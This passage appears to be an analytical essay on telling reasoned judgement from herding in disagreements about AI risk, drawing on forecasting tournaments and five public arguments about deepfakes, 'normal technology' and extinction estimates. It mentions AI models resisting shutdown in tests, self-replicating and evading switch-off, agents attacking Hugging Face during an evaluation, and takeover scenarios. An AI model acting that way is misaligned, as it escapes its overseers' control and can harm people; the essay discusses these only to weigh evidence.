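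The correlation that matters is between people's errors, because accurate opinions also agree. Fifty accurate thermometers give similar readings because they are all measuring the same temperature. Researchers can measure correlated errors directly only on questions whose answers are known. For other questions, they can trace each opinion to the tests, papers and people it relies on, and ask what each person thought before hearing from the rest. If 50 articles about a dangerous AI system cite only the same two experiments, they contain at most two pieces of evidence about it.

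This test can mislead when the shared source is very good. Fifty people who all relied on the 2011 study of births at Love Canal would count as roughly one assessment, but that assessment would be better evidence than the separate impressions of 50 neighbours.

### Response to evidence

Almost everyone can cite evidence for their view, so a stricter test is to ask whether different evidence would have changed their mind.

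Probability theory requires a person's present estimate to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning a result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone puts the danger from AI at 10 per cent and thinks a new model has a 50 per cent chance of resisting shutdown in a test. If resistance would raise their estimate to 16 per cent, compliance must lower it to 4 per cent.

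Some people hold opinions that no result could change, and don't notice. An alarmed person may treat a model's resistance as proof of danger and its compliance as proof that it is hiding its intentions. A dismissive person may take a model's failures to mean that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, and its successes to mean that engineers have it under control.

Researchers can test for this by asking people to write down, before a result is known, what they would believe after each outcome. They can also present evidence and measure how far people update their beliefs in line with it. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) used the second approach to compare people of different political views in two American studies with 6,181 participants. It defined rigidity as updating beliefs less in line with the evidence, a better definition than refusing to agree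 with the researcher.

People with very low estimates of AI risk can look stubborn even when they respond correctly to evidence. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as it is otherwise. It should raise an estimate of 25 per cent to 77 per cent, but an estimate of 0.1 per cent only to about 1 per cent. Measured in percentage points, the second person seems to have almost ignored the finding, although both multiplied their odds by ten.

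People can also respond well to evidence about a belief they first adopted for bad reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which an AI system offered people evidence tailored to the conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. So someone who revises an opinion in response to evidence may still have first adopted it by copying their friends.

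### Predictions that can fail

People can keep a vague opinion whatever happens. Someone who believes "AI is hitting a wall" can go on believing it through a year of rapid progress if they never said where the wall was, and someone who believes "AI is getting out of control" can do the same through a quiet year. A dated prediction with a probability attached is harder to explain away, and when people make such predictions separately, others can check how accurate they were instead of relying only on the fact that they agree.

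A common way to score such predictions is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the event occurs, a forecast of 10 per cent gets a penalty of 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent gets 0.16. A single score means little, because an event with a probability of 20 per cent should fail to happen four times in five. The comparison therefore needs many forecasts.

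Optimists about AI safety who expected slow development have mostly predicted recent progress badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, although superforecasters have an outstanding record of predicting near-term events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself.

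But someone could correctly forecast what AI will be able to do, down to every test score, and still be wrong about the harm it will cause or whether people will keep control of it. A good forecasting record doesn't prove independent thought either, since a person can earn one by copying a good forecaster.

### Public and private statements

If people say the same thing anonymously as they do publicly, fear of disapproval is probably not the reason. The paired surveys that Kuran and Sunstein proposed can measure the difference between public and anonymous answers.

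The test detects only reputational cascades. Entin, who believed in the dangerous dump because all his friends did, would have given the same answer in a secret ballot. A gap between private and public answers can also have an innocent explanation. An employee may describe a worrying experiment in an anonymous survey but keep quiet about it in public because the results are confidential.

### The opposing case

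People who adopt a conclusion because others hold it often know only the weakest arguments against it. They might dismiss AI risk by pointing out that chatbots do not hate us, without answering the argument that a system could resist shutdown merely because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. The same problem arises when someone defends alarm by showing that machines can be intelligent, since the strongest objection may be that smaller failures would warn people in time to prevent a larger one.

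One way to measure whether people understand a view they reject is to have them write the best case for it, mix their attempts with statements by people who hold it, and ask its supporters to pick out the impostors.

Failing this test doesn't always reflect badly on someone, because nobody has time to master every argument for every unlikely claim. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the plans. Passing can also mislead, because a good trial lawyer could argue either side of the AI debate fluently without the arguments affecting what they believe.

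### Equal scrutiny

People can reason carefully from the evidence and still go wrong if they consider only the evidence they like. They may accept a study they like because it could be right and reject one they dislike because it could be wrong, even though nearly any study could be either.

To test whether people judge a study by its conclusion, researchers could write two versions of a report on an AI safety experiment, identical except that one finds dangerous behaviour and the other finds none. They would give each version to half of a group of sceptics and half of a group of people worried about AI risk, and ask everyone to rate the experiment's method. Since the method is the same in both, any difference in ratings between the versions must come from the result.

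Unequal scrutiny is not always a fault. Suppose an experiment gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, and it indicates danger. Someone who previously thought the danger 50 per cent likely to be real should now be 90 per cent sure of it, but someone who thought it 1 per cent likely should be only 8.3 per cent sure. The second person can reasonably suspect a mistake and ask for the experiment to be repeated. Unequal scrutiny therefore counts against people only when it is greater than their earlier evidence can justify, and it is hard to judge whether their earlier opinion was well founded.

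### Why financial interest is a weak test

Money can usually explain whatever a person says about AI, so asking who is paying is a poor way to tell reasoned scepticism from herding, though many people ask only that. A company that builds AI may profit from calm, which reassures customers and regulators. It may also profit from alarm, because talk of immense power makes its product sound valuable and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. A safety researcher's salary depends on somebody taking the danger seriously, while a consultant who helps firms adopt AI needs them not to be too frightened.

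Beliefs also influence which jobs people take. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may go to work on safety, and someone who thinks it will cure diseases may found a company. Pay and opinion would then be correlated even if money had never changed anyone's mind.

If a person would call AI safe whether or not it was, their statement is not evidence of either safety or danger. Treating it as evidence of danger repeats the mistake of inferring that a claim is false from its origin. It can also lead people to discard good information. The leaders of AI companies had an obvious interest in optimistic forecasts of progress, yet by Todd's account they were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

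A person's financial interest is more informative when it changes or when their opinion goes against it. We can ask whether someone's opinion shifted after they sold their shares, or whether they said something likely to cost them money. We can also compare people with similar interests. In the autumn of 2026, employees of the same AI companies disagreed about whether their companies' strongest models could ever be released safely, and their pay does little to explain who took which side.

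### Forecasters who argued for months

The best evidence on how informed people behave when they disagree about AI comes from projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022 and rewarded them for persuading one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that the participants exchanged millions of words but hardly converged, and that they disagreed most about AI.

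After the results came out in July 2023, critics suspected that the participants had not really engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many of them might be new to the arguments, and one participant, Peter McCluskey, had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive project that April and May, partly to test such doubts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

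Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven people worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
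| The same: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

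Even the small convergence in the first two rows had little to do with debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited events outside the project, saying that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics did not think the danger was negligible. They expected very powerful AI this century, and several described their own low estimates as worryingly high. A 0.12 per cent chance of losing nearly all of eight billion people is an expected loss of almost ten million lives. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

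When Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and worried participants for the other side's best arguments, their answers largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics knew the argument that AI systems with many different goals might all seek resources and resist shutdown, and the worried participants knew the argument that killing everyone is extremely difficult. Some participants on each side still felt misunderstood.

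Both groups could also name evidence that would change their estimates. One question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant thought this 25 per cent likely and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. But although this was among the best of some 250 proposed questions, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant's estimate of catastrophe and a typical sceptic's only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

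People are not very reliable at predicting what would change their minds, though. The worried group considered a scenario in which AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of an eventual existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37 per cent. When they later spent about an hour on the question, it fell to 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any disasters. They also often expected particular new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet a few lowered their forecasts substantially during the project just because policymakers were paying more attention to the danger. Researchers who use this test should therefore check after the event how people actually responded.

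The result most suggestive of herding is that, among questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. If superforecasters as a group became much more worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

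Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly a reasonable use of evidence, since a trusted person who changes their mind has probably learned something. They may well be right, but informational cascades work the same way. If the five researchers watch one another as closely as others watch them, one researcher's change of mind could spread to the other four and then to everyone who relies on them.

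### What later results added

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

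The superforecasters came closer on green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters had apparently expected slower change on both subjects, which made their forecasts better for hydrogen but worse for AI. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions combined.

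Participants' accuracy on the settled questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. This seriously limits the test of predictions, at least so far, because neither side can use its record to claim authority on extinction.

The settled questions also bear on whether the participants judged independently. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which could not have happened if they had all made the same errors. On AI progress, however, most of them erred in the same direction, so taking the median could not remove that error.

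The two kinds of forecaster have since moved closer together, more because of events than argument. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, and in spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10 with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

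Both groups most likely moved up because they had watched nine months of rapid progress. Some superforecasters may have copied the experts, whose earlier answers were public. But if the groups had only been copying each other, the experts should have moved down, and they moved up. General excitement is also a poor explanation, because the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

People can agree that AI is important without agreeing that it is dangerous, since agriculture scores 9 for importance. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* put experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 forecasts, which concerned a worse outcome over a longer period.

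### What lasting disagreement implies

If intelligent people argue for 80 hours and do not converge, that doesn't prove that either side is following its herd. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to suggest otherwise. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, two rational people who start with the same priors, and who have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final estimates, must end up with the same estimate. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence of what the other knows, and adjusts until they agree.

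But the theorem requires identical priors, and these forecasters did not have them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

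People can disagree like this even when they agree on every detail. Suppose the outcome depends on five independent events, each as likely to go well as badly. Someone who thinks humanity dies only if all five go badly will put the chance of extinction at about 3 per cent, while someone who thinks humanity survives only if all five go well will put it at about 97 per cent. One participant in the 2023 project called these views "default-success" and "default-failure". More debate about the five events would not reduce the disagreement, because both people already assign them the same probabilities.

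Participants in adversarial collaborations also often fail to converge on subjects unrelated to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The disagreement is some evidence against the simplest kind of herding. A belief held only because others hold it should be fragile, and these people kept theirs through weeks of contact with well-informed opponents. The disagreement also counts against the idea that everyone who studies AI has joined a single cascade, since that would have left experts much closer to agreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts,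 and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Two herds could still produce the same pattern. The organisers of the 2023 project chose people because they disagreed strongly and could argue well, so few were likely to give way in eight weeks. Participants also had colleagues and friends to return to. If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.3, its 11 members would count as fewer than three independent judges, however long they had studied the question.

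An experiment could help distinguish deference from reasoning. Researchers would tell one group of sceptics that a named, respected superforecaster had become much more worried about AI, without saying why. A second group would read the reasons without the name, and a third would receive both. Worried participants would be split into the same three groups, but the information would concern a safety researcher who had become calmer. If the name alone changed people's views about as much as the name and reasons together, they would be deferring to someone they trust. They would be following the argument if the anonymous reasons accounted for most of the change.

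## The tests applied to arguments about AI

Participants in the 2023 forecasting project spent weeks explaining their reasoning, but most people encounter arguments about AI in essays, news stories or posts on X. The six tests are whether people have independent sources, respond to evidence, make predictions that can fail, say the same things in private as in public, understand the opposing case and scrutinise both sides equally. Four of the five positions examined here are sceptical of some alarm about AI, and the fifth is an expression of alarm. They are prominent examples rather than a random sample, so they cannot show which side generally reasons better.

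### Election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Later that year the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined that year's election fakes in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the difficulty of making fakes never held political liars back. People could already make them cheaply, AI does not make it cheaper to reach an audience, and voters mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe.

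Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that *Wired* had collected. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. They estimated that anyone could have made content similar to each of the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. According to a count they cite from the American election, "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down videos, outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one.

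This is a good candidate for a reasoned correction. The two had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation, and the cases, which other people collected, could have proved them wrong. They also corrected an error that had favoured their view. An earlier version said that most of the uses were not deceptive, but the figure was exactly half. However, they judged the intentions and estimated the costs themselves, and they acknowledge that the database may have many gaps.

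The support from other experts is less independent than it looks. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reached a similar conclusion, and the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that the study matched his own analysis. But Schneier is also one of the experts PolitiFact quotes.

PolitiFact also quotes a researcher, Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. A count of deceptive clips could miss that harm, because an obvious fake can still make people angry. AI's cost savings also matter more at scale. The man who faked a phone call from President Joe Biden said it took him 20 minutes and $1. AI saves only a few hundred dollars on one such recording, but a thousand different recordings would cost $1,000 with AI and perhaps $300,000 without it.

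Deepfakes have since become much more common in American campaigns, according to The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), and most state laws on them require only disclosure. Their wider use doesn't show that they change votes. A stronger challenge is evidence about persuasion in conversation, which the study of fakes did not measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in text chats. Of participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group of human persuaders.

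Kapoor and Narayanan thought it was extremely hard to convince people of false claims that go against their politics. The experiment does not refute this, because it tested persuasion in general rather than persuasion with false claims. But they also doubted that better technology would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and that forecast is now much less secure than their findings about 2024. They wrote that they had seen no evidence of AI models persuading voters on a large scale, so such evidence should change their minds.

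### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes a much broader argument. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. Before a new ability can change the world, someone has to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene, so rapid progress in the laboratory may not change the world outside as quickly.

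Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from how slowly people adopt AI. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. Radiology is another example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that many people in charge of AI strategy at companies already shared their view. This suggests some independent agreement, although people who disagreed may have been less likely to seek them out.

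Kapoor and Narayanan had written in their guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, and that controlling AI systems did not seem particularly hard, even without solving alignment, the problem of giving them the right goals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now say that control is not a solved problem.

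They also counted the incident as a success for their theory, because they had expected dangerous behaviour to become visible before it could do serious harm. The incident fits that pattern, but a small incident would also be the first sign of trouble if much larger ones were on the way. If small incidents always support the theory, only a disaster could count against it.

The two have said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, would make them doubt their whole framework. In 2025 they argued that their thesis would survive this, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" there was a break of this kind. That condition makes the view easier to test, but it also exempts the case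 that most worries its critics. Narayanan's more useful prediction is that even if AI could do every task in most intellectual jobs, there would be no sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but later experiments count against this. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, paid them to prepare and let them choose the topics. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, though donors may have been glad to give, so this did not quite test persuasion against people's own interests. AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when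 the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that computing speed gives AI a decisive advantage in chess, but expected the same to be true of few other tasks.

The best reply to their framework is theahura's *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), which argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, companies could replace the people at each bottleneck who are supposed to slow AI down. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Neither argument shows that the bottlenecks will disappear, because laws could keep people in charge in hospitals and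 courts even where AI would do better.

Some critics object from the other direction. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk about AI in education, rejects the label, and Prospect's writer agreed with most of the argument but worried about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor do not mean that AI is harmless. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls for a broad set of defences against AI's risks, centred on society's resilience.

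### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Two days after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Gary Marcus published a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many other real risks, and that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. But he argues that even a superintelligent system that wanted to take over and that nobody could unplug would still need a way to kill every person, and he has never seen anyone explain that step with any sophistication. A system could presumably win a war against humanity and still leave survivors.

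Marcus reached this view long before September 2026. In June 2023 he called the threat of extinction overblown, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Yet he had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, so he was not simply following either camp. He also knows the opposing case, having reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he considers the best attempt at that case. His verdict in the review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

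He is less demanding about some of his own claims. He writes that talk of doom has made AI companies richer because investors put in billions more each time. But investors may have been responding to what the systems could do, and the two explanations are hard to separate. He did defend Coxon against false stories about Coxon's career, which suggests he wasn't only trying to win the argument. His first reaction, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, was that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a plausible account of thinking inside the companies.

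A worried reader could reply that you can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing how it will beat you. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that within about a year, AI went from never winning a match of Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Those professionals could not have said in advance which moves would defeat them. But unlike a game of Go, which always has a loser, a conflict between people and machines could end in many ways short of extinction. Lawfare, reviewing the book, identifies three questions it leaves unsettled, which Marcus has not settled either: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

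A detailed and realistic route to extinction would answer Marcus's main objection. Surviving past 2030 would not tell us much. Suppose the chance of extinction over the ten years from September 2026 is 10 per cent, spread evenly. The chance that it happens by the end of 2030, 4.3 years later, is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4 per cent. So even someone who accepts that estimate should expect Marcus's headline to prove right.

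### Ball on the industry's story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the public is having the wrong conversation about AI. He writes that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by exploiting the public's deference to technologists and old stories about intelligent machines. He says these stories make AI seem to have a will of its own, so people ask what it might do to us and forget to ask what companies are doing. Ball does not accuse the worried researchers of lying, and in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (September 2026) he said he thought Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere.

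Ball's best evidence is the coverage of the attack on Hugging Face. News reports said the AI had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. He also objects to a report on the incident that described the agents as "recruiters" and "coordinators" while saying little about the company's conduct.

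The claim under the October headline that the industry imposed the story is harder to reconcile with the history. Ball mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares work at a non-profit institute that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. The body of Ball's essay supports a weaker and more plausible claim, that companies took advantage of a story that already existed.

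Kapoor and Narayanan offer the best reply to his account of the Hugging Face incident. They agree that known precautions would have prevented it, but they do not expect those precautions to be enough for more capable agents. A careless company can also have dangerous technology, and if companies leave safeguards off, there is more reason to worry about what they build next. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines hostility to the industry with concern about catastrophe, so people can distrust AI companies without dismissing the danger.

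It is hard to say what would change Ball's mind, because he says his real objection is to the framing, not the probabilities. A proper derivation of Hubinger's number would answer one of his complaints, but no event in the next few years would obviously refute the rest. Ball also criticises optimistic hype, including the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. But he lists "deepfake subversion of democracy" among the real dangers, a claim that the 2024 cases did little to support. He also criticises Coxon's answer to a television interviewer, which is easier to attack than a book-length argument.

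The headline of his September article was that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Hinton's remark about radiologists is a good example. But Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic about recent progress.

Other writers made points similar to Ball's. Two weeks after his first article, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that misleading metaphors were distorting the debate. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo noticed that critics, mostly left-leaning, were reflexively dismissing Coxon's warning as another industry scare. Some of these critics were probably copying one another, but writers who separately noticed the same bad headlines can also produce similar articles. Ball cites several academics who had made related points, and his writing doesn't show what he thought before reading them.

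### Estimates of about 10 per cent

Hubinger estimates a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade. The argument behind estimates like this is that AI could surpass human ability, that systems much more capable than humans would probably pursue their own goals, and that nobody knows how to make sure those goals are safe. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

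Someone who doubts each step of the argument for AI risk can still arrive at a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40 per cent chance that it would then take over, and a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent. The inputs are invented, but they show how one mistaken assumption can skew the estimates of everyone who shares it. If the true chance of superintelligence within ten years were 10 per cent, everyone who had used 50 would have to lower their final estimate to 2 per cent. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence could and would seek to dominate the world, but more dispute about the last step, whether this would lead to extinction.

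Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, collected estimates from well-known people. Dario Amodei's was 10 to 25 per cent, Elon Musk's 10 to 30, and Yudkowsky's above 95, while Sam Altman would say only that his was above zero. If everyone had been copying a single number, the estimates should have been closer together. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures that Hinton gave before September 2026. He suggested 10 per cent over 20 years, and in April 2024 he said the existential threat was above 50 per cent.

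But the agreement that September adds less evidence than it seems to. Hubinger gave his figure while agreeing with Coxon. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable", which endorses it without adding a new calculation. It is also higher than one of his own figures, a 10 per cent risk over 20 years, which is about 5 per cent over the first ten if spread evenly. Marshall also describes a small community of AI researchers who compare their probabilities, and 10 per cent is a convenient round number. The worry seems to have several origins, but the September figures at least partly repeat one another, and nobody has published the separate calculations that would show how much.

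Shendruk replies that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign". Meteorologists can check their forecasts against centuries of weather, but no one has data on extinctions caused by AI. She is right that the percentage sign can make a guess look like a measurement. In the 2022 tournament, even the most worried group of specialists had a median estimate of only 4.75 per cent by 2100. But people still have to decide what to do without data on such extinctions, and a very low estimate has no better statistical support than a high one. Using numbers also lets readers see disagreements that a vague phrase such as "a real possibility" would hide.

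Hubinger is concerned partly because Anthropic lacks a plan for making superintelligence safe, so a convincing plan should lower his estimate. His forecast has a date and a probability, but it will be almost impossible to score meaningfully. If humanity is still here in 2036, forecasts of 10 per cent and 1 per cent will both look excellent, with squared penalties of 0.01 and 0.0001.

### Results of the tests

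In the table, an argument passes on predictions if events have already confirmed one of its claims that could have proved false. It fails if there is no early way to tell whether its main claim is right.

| Test | Election deepfakes | Normal technology | Marcus | Ball | Estimates of about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | Partly | Partly | Pass | Cannot tell | Partly |
| Response to evidence | Partly | Pass | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
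| Predictions that can fail | Pass for 2024 | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Public and private statements | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Partly |
| The opposing case | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | Cannot tell |
| Equal scrutiny | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Cannot tell |

The arguments that pass the test on the opposing case engage with it in different ways. The deepfake study answers the objection that the technology will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor have held eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagree with them, and Marcus reviewed his opponents' book in detail.

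Two of the tests give opposite results for the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor lose credit because some of their expectations were wrong, but gain credit for admitting it. A record with no errors can be a worse sign than a mixed one, because writers who never make predictions have no such errors to admit.

Hubinger does best on candor, the test from which we learn least about anyone else. He said under his own name what Coxon described colleagues saying in private, so it is unlikely that he was hiding his fears. But he could be candid and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Marcus has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He has an independent history and knows the other side well, but survival until 2031 would barely test the claim in his headline.

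Ball has the weakest results of the four sceptical positions, but his point about OpenAI's missing safeguards is sound, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept much the same point. It can be checked separately, so his poor overall result is no reason to reject it. Ten of the 30 entries are "cannot tell", five of them in the columns for Ball and Marcus. Settling most of the ten would take anonymous surveys, or a record of what people believed before they heard from others, rather than more published writing.

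### What others make of an argument

People can adopt a carefully reasoned argument by imitating others, without examining it themselves. After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged. Its authors found this strange, because the paper had never claimed that AI's abilities would stop improving. It argued that society would change slowly even if those abilities improved quickly. Anyone who adopted this view because of one weak product had joined a cascade towards a thesis that did not depend on that product.

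The study of deepfakes has a similar problem. It warns about sexual images made without consent and about politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, but its subtitle says that political misinformation is not an AI problem. A reader could easily take this to mean that fears about fake images are exaggerated in general. Marcus's essay is equally easy to misuse. Anyone who cites it to support Donald Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax has to leave out the risks that Marcus accepts as real.

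Alarming claims also change as people repeat them. Hubinger gave a 10 per cent risk "within the next decade", meaning by about 2036, while Coxon warned about the end of this decade and gave no percentage. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two in its headline. Shendruk made the same mistake in an article criticising the number, a few lines after quoting Hubinger's actual words. If Hubinger's 10 per cent is spread evenly over the decade, the risk by the end of 2030 is 4.4 per cent, so giving it as 10 per cent more than doubles it.
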